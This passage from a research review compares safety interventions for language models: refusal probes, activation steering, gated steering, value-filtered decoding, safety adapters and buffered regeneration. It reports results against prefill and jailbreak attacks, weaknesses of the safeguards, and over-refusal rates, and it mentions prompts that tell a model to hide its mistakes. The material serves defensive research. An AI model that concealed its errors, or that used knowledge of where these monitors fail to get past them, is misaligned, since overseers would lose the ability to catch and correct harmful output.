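1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary branch of the answer, reusing the stored keys and values.
2. It inserts the assistant header in the branch and lets the model write up to 20 tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops the original answer.
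4. Otherwise, it discards the branch and the original answer continues unchanged.

The probe version runs the model once over the inserted header, without generating any text in the branch, and passes the hidden state at one of the header's tokens to a linear probe. If the probe classifies the state as harmful, the answer stops. To train such probes, Zhang and colleagues took harmful and harmless answers, cut them at 500 tokens, inserted a header every 25 tokens and recorded the hidden states. This gave them 600,000 training examples, and the probes classified more than 99.5 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

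### Results at depth

The table gives refusal rates for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of harmful text. The self-check row refers to a prompt that asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. Granite Guardian is a separate classifier from IBM that reads the request and the answer.

| Safeguard | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
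| Recovery training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Self-check prompt | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 99.6 | 98.0 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Rethinking version | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Probe version | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The probe version stayed near 100 per cent at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the answers used to train it. The rethinking version depends on how readily the model already refuses, so it did worse on weakly trained models, such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The probe still worked on that model, whose hidden states evidently differed for harmful answers even when it didn't refuse. The researchers could test only the rethinking version on Claude Sonnet 4, because outsiders cannot read its hidden states. They imitated the header by adding an extra assistant turn, which raised refusals to at least 90 per cent at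 every depth.

The probe's harmful training examples came from a jailbroken GPT model, apparently the same one that wrote the test answers. This weakens the results, because the probe may have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harmful content.

A further experiment partly answers this concern because the models wrote the harmful text themselves. Zhang and colleagues attacked them with four automated jailbreak methods and ran a check every 25 tokens. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate for Gemma 2 9B was 76.5 per cent without a safeguard, 62.5 with recovery training, 19.5 with the rethinking version and 2.0 with the probe. For a small Mistral model, the rethinking version reduced the rate only from 98.0 to 60.0 per cent, while the probe reduced it to 2.0. These figures count an attack as stopped if any check raises an alarm, however much harmful text came before it,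 and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of that text may reach the user.

False alarms were rare. The probe flagged 0.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions and at most 1.8 per cent of the items in seven standard capability tests, while the rethinking version flagged 6.2 per cent of XSTest. Unmodified Gemma 2 9B refused 14.0 per cent of XSTest. The probe and rethinking figures seem to count only alarms from the checks, so users would still encounter the model's own mistaken refusals.

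A probe check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, whatever the length of the answer, which is roughly what generating one more token requires. A separate classifier that reread a 10,000-token answer took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes. With a check every 25 tokens, a 300-token answer would need 12 probe checks, or about 0.3 seconds if they ran one after another. The rethinking version requires more computation, because a 20-token branch every 100 tokens increases the number of tokens generated by up to a fifth, and one every 25 tokens increases it by up to four-fifths.

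### Tests on newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) repeated the 500-token test on two newer small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, and on the older Llama 3.1 8B. It also retested both versions of Any-Depth Alignment and introduced a new method, J-Anchor. The table shows the attack success rate on StrongREJECT after 500 supplied tokens, and over-refusal on XSTest without a prefill. Lower is better for both.

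| Model | Measure | No safeguard | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 90.4 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal | 7.6 | 40.8 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Attack success | 92.3 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Over-refusal | 12.0 | 37.6 | 60.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Attack success | 91.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Over-refusal | 6.0 | 48.0 | 40.8 | 6.4 |

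The weakness at depth was still present in 2026, at least in small open models answering without a reasoning stage. Inserting a header still prevents most harmful continuations, but it also makes the newer models refuse many harmless questions. The probe added less than one percentage point of over-refusal on Llama 3.1 8B, in line with the original results, but 48 points on Gemma 4 E4B. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, who may not have tuned the older one as carefully as their own. Even so, Any-Depth Alignment's low rate of false alarms now seems specific to particular models, so a developer would have to check it again for each new one.

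### Steering throughout the answer

Any-Depth Alignment monitors the answer and sometimes stops it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, go further and steer the model throughout its response. Their reasons are that shallow safety alignment leaves the later tokens unprotected, and that other researchers had found that some kinds of bad behaviour correspond to directions in the hidden states, which steering can counteract.

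The experiments, published in April 2026, did not involve harmful requests. A malicious system prompt told the model either to conceal a mistake it had made or to treat a distressed user dismissively, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. Herbster and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Fixed steering** adds the same vector to every token.
- **Target steering** changes a token only if its score along the steering direction is below a threshold m, and then moves the score to a set target.
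- **Mirror steering** uses the same threshold but adds 2α(m − score), so it pushes badly misaligned tokens furthest.

With α = 1, mirror steering moves a token from one unit below the threshold to one unit above it. The best setting for honesty was α = 4, which moves the same token to seven units above the threshold. Even the selective methods therefore made large changes to the tokens they steered.

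The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model graded its honesty from 0 to 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With an honest system prompt and no steering, Llama scored 93 for honesty.

| Method | Honesty, prompt and answer steered | Honesty, answer steered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 24 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | 75 | 38 | about 69 |
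| Target | 77 | 42 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 42 | 78.9 |

Steering recovered much of the lost honesty, but the most effective methods greatly reduced accuracy on MMLU. Target steering reduced it the most because ordinary exam text also fell below the honesty threshold, so the method kept altering tokens that needed no correction. Compassion was easier to restore. All three methods raised it from 25 to between 71 and 78, and mirror steering left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. The effect lasted in conversations of five to ten turns, but fixed steering made the model repeat itself. None of the methods measurably slowed generation.

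The comparison between the two honesty columns is the most relevant to timing. Steering every token of the answer, but not the prompt, achieved much less than steering both. The same was true of compassion and of a second model, Qwen3.6 27B. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the answer begins. They did not test steering the prompt alone, or the prompt and the first few answer tokens, so they have not shown that steering needs to continue throughout the answer. Their results are compatible with much of the benefit coming from changes made before the first word.

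The same honesty vector did help when the misalignment came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which made 40.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Target steering reduced this to 24.2 per cent and mirror steering to 20.8 per cent. A fault in the weights can affect any token, so this case is a better reason than a malicious prompt to keep a safeguard running throughout the response, although steering only partly corrected the misalignment.

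### Looking one token ahead

A safeguard can also act at every step by choosing among possible continuations. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, Safe Beam Search, which requires a specially trained model. During pretraining, they inserted a warning tag at a random 5 per cent or so of positions in unsafe text, and never in safe text. The model therefore learned to predict the tag when the surrounding text was unsafe.

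Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each with its most probable next tokens, and retains the most probable results. Safe Beam Search also calculates, for each extended candidate, the probability that the next token would be the warning tag. The tag never has to appear in the answer. The search discards the half of the candidates for which the tag is most probable, then keeps the most probable of the rest. If it keeps two partial answers and tries four tokens for each, it has eight candidates, removes the four riskiest, and keeps the two most probable of the other four.

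Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary safety tuning brought attack success close to zero with or without the special pretraining. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, the attack success rate rose to 38.8 per cent for the standard model, 20.0 per cent for a model pretrained on safer data, and about 8 per cent when the warning tags were added. The experiment does not isolate the benefit of checking at every step, because most of the improvement came from changes to the training data.

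The method also ranks candidates only against one another, so it keeps half and discards half even when all are harmless or all are harmful. After a long harmful prefill, the least risky next token may still continue the harmful answer. Looking ahead at all eight candidates in the example also means running the model on eight texts at each step, while ordinary beam search would need only two.

### Which positions have to change

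An intervention can be able to act at any point in a response without altering every token. Any-Depth Alignment does this without changing any of the answer's hidden states. It checks for harm at intervals and, if it finds any, stops the answer or replaces it with a refusal. Its success supports monitoring the whole response and intervening when necessary, but gives no reason to alter every token of a harmless answer.

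J-Anchor provides more direct evidence about writing. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a hidden state will affect the words a model later produces. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" define a set of refusal directions, and words such as "illegal" define a harmfulness direction. Yang, Zhao and Li tracked the refusal and harmfulness signals through a supplied harmful answer. Both weakened, but refusal fell to the level typical of harmless requests while harmfulness stayed above it.

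Their method tries to restore what the refusal signal has lost. At the assistant header, before any supplied text, it measures both signals in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests. If neither is high enough, it leaves the request alone. Otherwise, it sets a target for each refusal direction:

target = ρ × (the larger of the refusal and harmfulness scores at the header)

With ρ = 3, a refusal score of 1 and a harmfulness score of 2, the target is 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 at a later position, the method adds enough of the direction to raise it by 5.5. Once the model is writing freely, the method does this only when the refusal score is below its original value at the header.

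Yang, Zhao and Li then restricted J-Anchor to different parts of the text. When Qwen3.5 4B was supplied with 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 91.7 per cent without a safeguard. It was 18.2 per cent when J-Anchor changed only the hidden states of the supplied text, 4.8 per cent when it changed only those of newly generated tokens, and zero when it changed both. An intervention that began 500 tokens into a harmful answer could therefore still stop most attacks. Such a method should not run on every request, because without the rule that leaves harmless requests alone, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87 to 43 per cent.

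Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that later tokens play a much smaller role. Giving Qwen2.5 1.5B a short affirmative prefill reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent. Kwon then added a direction associated with harmful requests to different parts of the answer, defined as the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Positions changed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
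| First token only | 9 |
| First half | 42 |
| Second half, at double strength | 6 |
| Whole answer | 41 |

This evidence suggests that intervening on one token is too little, but that intervening on every token is unnecessary. However, the whole stretch was only about 20 tokens long, so its "second half" began about 10 tokens in, when most depth tests have barely started. The choice of vector also mattered. Refusals rose to 74 per cent when Kwon took the average difference between the model's states while refusing and while complying, and added it to the early generated tokens. J-Anchor restores several directions at once, in many layers, which may be why it works so much later in an answer.

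### Openings the model did not write

Nearly all the evidence on how far into a response safety interventions must act comes from prefills, where the model is given an opening it would probably never have written itself. The request before the prefill is usually an undisguised harmful one. Kwon points out that a prefill cannot alter the hidden states of the prompt, because the prompt comes first. In his main test, a probe at the last prompt token flagged every harmful request without a false alarm. Reading once, before the answer, may therefore be enough to detect the harmful request behind a prefill, even when the model fails to refuse it. This supports probing the prompt, but Kwon's probe is not yet a working detector, because it was far less sensitive to harmful requests phrased differently from its training examples.

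When a model starts a harmful answer itself, the cause is in the prompt, the weights or the sampling. A jailbreak changes the prompt and may hide the harm at the position Kwon's probe reads. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were still hard to tell apart immediately after the prompt. Checks during the answer have their clearest advantage in these cases, and Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment is better evidence for such checks than any prefill test.

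Some evidence also suggests that models seldom recover from harmful text they wrote themselves. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a test of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on 1,000 harmful prompts. Most of the models rarely produced harmful reasoning, but when they did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. Prefill tests measure only how often a model continues a harmful answer once it has been started. An attack success rate of 90 per cent after 500 supplied tokens therefore doesn't show how often the model would get that far without help.

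## The case for changing only selected tokens

If a model seldom writes harmful text without an attacker's help, a safeguard that alters every token mostly alters text that needed no correction. Each needless change can make the writing less fluent, lower the model's accuracy or turn a helpful reply into a refusal. A third group of researchers therefore proposes inspecting the answer as the model writes it and changing it only where it goes wrong. The safeguard can then still act late in an answer, when an intervention at the opening has already ended.

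The proposal depends on a score that picks out the right tokens. If the score picks tokens poorly, selective steering can do more damage than steering every token, as Herbster and colleagues' target steering did on exam questions.

### The allocation problem

Steering every token differs from steering a few in both the amount of steering and its placement. To isolate placement, Eshraghi and colleagues, in *Right Token, Right Time*, compare methods that share the same direction, strength and budget p (the fraction of tokens steered) and differ only in which tokens they steer. With p = 0.2, each method steers about 60 tokens of a 300-token answer.

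If steering had the same effect at every token, methods that steered the same share of tokens would change behaviour by the same average amount, so any consistent difference between them means that some tokens respond more than others. To keep the shares equal, the researchers tuned one number per method on separate prompts. They kept steering on during tuning because it changes the scores used for later decisions. In the tests, each method's share stayed within four percentage points of its target.

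### Choosing tokens at random

The simplest gate is a weighted coin flip at each token. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested this in July on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. They tried to make the models' continuations of web text less toxic and, in a separate task, to make the models express fear or sadness.

In the Llama model, steering a random half of the positions gave more than 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity that full steering achieved. For emotions, steering 70 per cent of positions gave a little over 75 per cent of the full effect, which is hardly better than proportional. The case that most steering is redundant is therefore strong for toxicity but weak for emotion. Text quality fell as more tokens were steered. In Gemma, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, so lower is more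 fluent) both rose steadily with the share of positions steered.

These comparisons used a single strength, chosen for steering every token. When the researchers retuned the strength for each share of tokens steered, the best strength rose as the share fell. Sparse steering can therefore partly compensate for fewer interventions by making each one stronger, as Zhu and Zhu's one-token method does.

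In the July paper, Eshraghi and colleagues also tested a gate that decides at random, once per sequence and with probability p, whether to steer the first 32 or 64 positions and no others. For fear in the Llama model, scattered steering at p = 0.5 had roughly twice the effect of the 32-position window at the same p. This does not show that a token near the start matters less than a later one, because p means different things in the two methods and the number of steered tokens was not matched. With the window, half the sequences received no steering, and the rest received it only at the beginning.

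### A gate with memory

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi and colleagues) compares a random gate, which ignores the text being generated, with two gates that use the model's hidden state. The first, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers the tokens that least match the desired behaviour, those with a score s_t ≤ τ. CFP has no memory, so it cannot distinguish a single low-scoring token in a well-behaved passage from the start of a long drift away from that behaviour.

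The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), borrows from the controllers that keep a room at a set temperature. It makes four calculations at each token:

1. Standardised score: ŝ_t = (s_t − μ) / σ
2. Error: e_t = s* − ŝ_t
3. Running error: ē_t = (1 − β)·ē_{t−1} + β·e_t
4. Chance of steering: p_t = p₀ + κ_p·e_t + κ_i·ē_t, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of scores on calibration text, and s* is the target level of alignment. The running error starts at zero and gives more weight to recent tokens. κ_p and κ_i set how strongly the gate reacts to the current error and the running error, and the researchers tune p₀ until the gate uses up its budget. The gate then steers with probability p_t.

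The published settings are s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2, which makes the memory about five tokens long. The following run uses those settings with invented scores and p₀ = −0.8.

| Token | Score ŝ_t | Error e_t | Running error ē_t | Chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.49 | 30% |
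| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.39 | 0% |

Tokens 2 to 4 have the same score, but the chance of steering rises because the problem persists. CFP would steer all three or none. A random gate with the same average would give each of the five tokens a 16 per cent chance, including the two that need no steering. The example fixes the scores in advance. In a real run, steering a token would tend to raise the next score and so reduce the chance of further steering.

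The memory has only a modest effect at these settings. A lasting error of size e eventually adds 1.2e to the chance of steering, while an error of the same size that flips sign at every token changes it by about 1.02e.

Feedback can also make a system swing back and forth. To rule this out, the researchers assume that a fraction φ of the current score carries over to the next token and that steering adds a fixed amount g. The gate is then stable if

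0 ≤ φ − g·κ_p < 1 and 0 ≤ g·κ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − g·κ_p) / β

With the published settings, the first condition requires g to be no larger than φ, which is below 1, and the second condition then holds. This means that steering one token must not move the next score by more than the fraction that carries over. The proof applies to this linear approximation and does not guarantee stability in a real language model.

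### Results at equal budgets

The tests of CFP and CLABS cover toxicity, fear and sadness, but not refusal of harmful requests. The models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, also had no chat training. The results therefore bear on whether placement matters in general, but they don't directly measure safety against misuse.

It mattered which tokens were steered. For both models and all three behaviours, CFP and CLABS changed the output more than any other gate with the same budget. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random gate and the two gates that steered where the model was uncertain about the next token. On emotion, CLABS achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the effect of full steering while steering about half the tokens.

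Most of the benefit came from using the current token's error. With half the tokens steered in Gemma, steering each token with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. CLABS lowered it by 0.21 using only the current error, by 0.15 using only the running error, and by 0.24 using the complete method. Including the running error thus added 0.03 to the reduction, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs.

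The researchers measured how much steering degraded responses to ordinary instructions, again using Gemma steered away from toxicity. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when they steered every token.

| Gate | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| Where the model is uncertain | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
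| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Steering every token raised perplexity by 18.2, while CLABS steered 80 per cent of tokens and raised it by only 3.5. Most of the damage therefore came from steering the remaining 20 per cent, which were mainly tokens that already matched the wanted behaviour. CLABS raised perplexity only slightly more than steering a random 20 per cent of tokens did.

Selective steering also did well on helpfulness when the aim was to reduce toxicity. One judge, GPT-5 mini, preferred the CLABS answers to the unsteered ones in 56.2 per cent of comparisons at the middle budget, against 50.1 per cent for random steering and 43.2 per cent for full steering. When the researchers steered towards fear instead, CLABS won only 44.6 per cent of comparisons, while a prompt asking for fear won 50.3 per cent. Steering towards fear pulls an answer away from the instruction, whereas reducing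 toxicity leaves most answers intact. Steering towards refusal is more like steering towards fear, because a refusal replaces the content of the answer. The toxicity results may therefore understate how much selective steering would reduce helpfulness when used to produce refusals.

### What makes steered text break down

The number of steered tokens is only one cause of damage. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, show that damage also depends on how well the vector fits the particular request. A difference-in-means vector is an average over many examples, so it rarely points in exactly the direction a given request needs. The researchers computed a separate direction for each test request and split the averaged vector into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it.

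They then shrank the orthogonal component from full size to zero in 25 steps, testing 25 strengths at each step. Another language model classified each output as normal, expressing the wanted concept, or corrupted. When they kept more of the component, both the concept and corrupted text appeared at lower strengths. Removing it entirely gave the most stable output.

In the main experiments, the vector acted on every token of the prompt, so the number of steered tokens stayed the same while the strength at which the text broke down changed. This complicates the claim that steering many tokens ruins the text. A vector that suits the request can be stronger before the text breaks down, and a poorly suited one may do harm even at only a few positions.

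The right strength is also hard to predict. Across 100 concepts, requests whose own directions were similar did not need similar strengths for the concept to appear (correlation −0.034). A single strength for all requests will be too weak for some and destructive for others. The main models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, are small and old, and the concepts came from text, code and mathematics rather than safety.

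### Steering harmful answers and sparing safe ones

Evidence on refusal itself comes from Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*. Their method sorts hidden states into 800 recurring patterns, which they call concepts, and edits a token only if its concept tends to occur in harmful responses. The harmfulness of a concept depends on how many training responses contain it (N), how many of those are harmful (H) and the overall share of harmful responses (r):

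smoothed harmful share = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

If a concept appears in 50 responses, 45 of them harmful, and r = 0.3, its score is 48/60 = 0.8. TRACE treats the concept as harmful because 0.8 is above the overall share of 0.3. The smoothing prevents a concept that appears in two or three responses from receiving an extreme score.

TRACE pairs each harmful concept with the nearest harmless one. At every token, it checks whether the model is producing a harmful concept. If so, it rotates the hidden state in the direction from the harmful concept's average state to the harmless concept's average state. The rotation is larger for more harmful concepts and doesn't change the length of the hidden state.

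The next table compares TRACE with adding the refusal direction and with CAST, which adds a refusal vector only if the prompt meets a learned condition. The requests come from the WildGuard data set. Attack success is measured on requests that the unsteered model answered harmfully, and refusals on those it answered safely. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Refusal direction | CAST | TRACE |
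|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 87.3 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusals | 24.8 | 96.5 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 85.4 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals | 30.7 | 92.7 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| InternLM3-8B | Attack success | 84.1 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 43.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | Refusals | 23.3 | 99.9 | 46.6 | 23.4 |

Adding the refusal direction stopped every attack, but at the strength used it made the models refuse almost everything, which would make them useless to most people. TRACE gave less protection, letting through between a third and three-fifths of the attacks, but left refusals nearly unchanged. It did better on a second data set, S-Eval, where attack success fell to between 6.2 and 24.9 per cent.

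TRACE also uses different directions and a different kind of edit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate. CAST is a closer test of gating. It roughly halved the refusals that the ungated direction caused, but its gate depends on the prompt and cannot respond to what the model later writes. In three of the six combinations of model and data set, TRACE missed one of the researchers' own four limits on text quality, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that degraded text may account for part of the fall in attack success.

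TRACE was selective mainly about which responses it edited heavily. In Qwen3-8B on WildGuard, it edited about 63 per cent of the tokens when the original response was harmful and about 11 per cent when it was safe, and both shares stayed roughly constant throughout the response. Signs of refusal and redirection appeared in the first quarter of the steered responses, but TRACE continued to detect and edit harmful concepts after that. When the original response was harmful, TRACE therefore worked much like steering throughout, and most of the reduction in edits came from responses that were already safe.

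### A limit on needless changes

A gate can also act on the choice of tokens without changing the hidden states. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V_t of a partial answer as the probability that the complete answer will be safe if the model continues normally. The method samples a candidate token, estimates the value with that token added, and accepts the token if the value is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it tries another candidate, and if none in the batch passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

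Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. With c = 0.2, the filter removes the first and rescales the others to 75 and 25 per cent. If all three had passed, their probabilities would not have changed. Several earlier methods instead multiply each probability by exp(λV_t), which shifts the choice of words even when every candidate would lead to a safe answer.

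The threshold also limits how often the filter disturbs an answer that would have been safe anyway. Let q be the chance that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely. The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V_t)/V_t, divided by their starting value, (1 − q)/q. Among answers that do end safely, this ratio starts at 1 and does not drift up or down on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, puts the chance that the ratio ever reaches a level L at no more than 1/L. For V_t to fall to c, the ratio must reach [(1 − c)/c] × [q/(1 − q)], so for that prompt

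chance of any needless change ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − q)/q]

If q = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the limit is 0.25 × 0.111, or about 2.8 per cent. If q falls to 0.5 and c is unchanged, the limit is 25 per cent. With a perfect estimate of value, the limit is the same for 50 tokens as for 5,000, even though every token is checked and each check could raise a false alarm.

No such perfect estimate exists, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network on the model's hidden states to predict the value. Because the network makes errors, the proof no longer holds. They recover a guarantee by choosing c on a separate set of safe answers so that the rate of needless changes stays below a target. In their tests, the actual rate followed the target closely.

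The filter gave good protection only when its targets allowed it to alter many safe answers. On three sets of prompts, it raised the share of harmless answers from 84, 76 and 86 per cent to 93.5, 93.5 and 92.5 per cent, with targets that allowed it to alter 45, 85 and 65 per cent of safe answers. This count is strict, because replacing a single token makes the whole answer count as altered, even though the new answer may be just as useful. The results still show that it is hard to improve safety greatly while tightly limiting needless changes. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the training data and judged the safety of the answers, which may have made the results look better than they were.

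### Switching a safety adapter on and off

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test of gating, because it compares the same intervention with and without a gate. The study uses models that accept images as well as text. The intervention is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can switch on and off. To train it, the researchers took unsafe answers, cut each one just before the first clearly risky token, and added a short transition and a safe continuation.

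A linear probe reads the last hidden state at each step and estimates the risk. An estimate above 0.8 triggers an alarm, which turns the adapter on for the next eight steps. Each new alarm restarts the count. For example, alarms at steps 10 and 14 would keep the adapter on from step 11 to step 22. An alarm cannot affect the token at its own step because the model has already computed that token's probabilities.

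The table gives scores for Qwen3.5-9B, and higher is better throughout. The safety average covers five tests, including XSTest, where a model scores by answering harmless questions as well as by refusing harmful ones.

| Setting | Safety average | XSTest | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 86.56 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| Adapter behind the gate | 88.88 | 90.50 | 67.64 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 81.33 | 60.44 |

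The gate kept most of the safety gain and avoided nearly all of the loss in general capability. In the four models that Ma and colleagues tested, leaving the adapter on reduced general capability by 4.6 to 16.2 points, while the gated version changed it by −1.5 to +1.2 points. In the two smallest models, the gated version also had a higher average safety score, because the permanent adapter made them refuse too many harmless questions.

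Part of this contrast may come from the training. The adapter learned to correct answers that were about to become unsafe, so running it from the first word of a harmless answer uses it in a situation it wasn't trained for. Ma and colleagues tried an intervention designed for permanent use, which trained the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. It reached a safety average of 88.85 but did more harm than running the adapter from the first word, leaving general capability at 44.95. A different intervention designed for permanent use might do less harm.

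The safety gain is also small and sensitive to tuning. Extending the window from eight steps to twelve lowered the safety average to 86.54, the level of the unmodified model. A longer correction should not remove the whole benefit, so the gain of about two points may not be reliable.

### Erasing text and writing it again

All these methods leave earlier tokens in place, even when an alarm shows that they led towards harm. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes some of them. It holds the most recent tokens, 40 in the main experiments, in a buffer that the user cannot yet see. A separate classifier checks the request and the answer after every 20 new tokens. If it detects harm, the software deletes the buffered tokens, restores the key-value cache to its earlier state and regenerates the passage with an intervention switched on. It allows up to five attempts.

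One of the interventions they tested is contrastive decoding, which lowers the score of each candidate token in proportion to the score that an unsafe model gives it. They ran it on Qwen2.5-7B with requests from BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts. Without any intervention, 12.28 per cent of responses were harmful. Contrastive decoding at full strength on every token reduced this to 6.55 per cent, but the responses won almost no comparisons with those of GPT-4o. With the buffer and classifier, the same intervention at the same strength reduced harmful responses to 4.57 per cent, and the responses won 49.63 per cent of comparisons. Targeting selected tokens therefore improved both safety and quality here, probably because intervening on every token had ruined the text.

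Hu and colleagues then compared repeated checking with a variant that needs less computation, which they call "single-intervention". After the first alarm, this variant deletes the buffer and stops checking. The alarm and deletion therefore happen only once, but the variant applies contrastive decoding to every remaining token.

| Strength | Harmful, repeated checks | Harmful, single alarm | Quality, repeated checks | Quality, single alarm |
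|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06 | 10.72 | 58.34 | 57.44 |
| 0.5 | 9.17 | 9.53 | 57.70 | 57.78 |
| 0.75 | 7.32 | 9.57 | 54.53 | 51.02 |
| 1 | 4.57 | 3.54 | 49.63 | 45.41 |

Repeated checking gave fewer harmful responses at every strength except the highest, where intervening continuously after one alarm was safer but lowered quality by about four points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong, consistent correction may be more robust than a series of local ones. Only the result at the highest strength supports this, and at a strength of 0.75 continuous intervention was clearly worse. At zero strength, the software just deletes the passage and samples it again, which was enough to lower the harmful share from 12.28 to about 10 per cent.

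Their own intervention changes the text in the model's context. After a deletion, the model generates a brief criticism of its answer so far, which fills the buffer and guides what follows. With repeated checks, this lowered the harmful share to 4.53 per cent and kept quality at 55.95, both better than the results of contrastive decoding at full strength. A few well-chosen words in the middle of a response can evidently redirect it, much as a refusal does at the beginning.

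The amount of text the software erased mattered more than the number of times it tried again. With a 20-token buffer, the share of harmful output stayed at around 4.5 per cent even when the software made extra attempts. Enlarging the buffer reduced that share to about 1 per cent with a single attempt, though users waited longer and quality declined. A larger buffer lets the classifier judge more text before the user sees any of it. It also removes more of the passage that led towards harm, so the model is less likely to continue in the same direction.

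## Whether a safe opening keeps the rest of the response safe

Erasing a longer passage worked better for Hu and colleagues partly because a model tends to continue in the same manner as the preceding text. Much of the dispute about timing depends on how strong this tendency is. A safeguard need only secure the first few words if a response that starts as a refusal nearly always stays one, but it has to remain available if the answer can change direction later.

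### A tendency that sustains both refusals and harm

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues call this tendency autoregressive consistency. Their definition applies to a model and a set of texts. For any margin ε, however small, there must be a position t_c such that

P(actual next token | text so far) > 1 − ε for every position after t_c

Once the model has processed enough of the text, it assigns almost all the probability to a single token at each step. Computer code comes close to this because its syntax often allows only one continuation.

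To test how well safety data fit the definition, Lyu and colleagues used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They gave two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction and the first part of one of its responses, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the response's next token. The probability rose sharply over the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, and then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for prose, because the same meaning can usually be worded in several ways.

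Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite this experiment. The refusals support intervening at the start, as does the finding by Qi and colleagues that a few words of refusal made base models nearly safe. The harmful answers support intervening throughout, because the model becomes as confident in continuing them as in continuing refusals. Autoregressive consistency means that the model tends to continue what it has begun, so it protects a refusal only until something turns the text toward a harmful answer.

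### Why training changes the opening most

The same tendency may explain why safety alignment is shallow in the first place. Suppose that a developer trains a base model on complete refusals. The opening is unfamiliar, because the model would otherwise have started to comply. Once the text reads "I'm sorry, but I", however, the model can already predict much of the rest, and has little left to learn from it. Lyu and colleagues turn this idea into a proof with four steps:

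1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities. Their sensitivity, measured as the overall size of the matrix of derivatives, is below √(2ε).
2. The scores depend on the model's weights. If C limits how fast the scores change with the weights, the sensitivity of the probabilities to the weights is below C·√(2ε).
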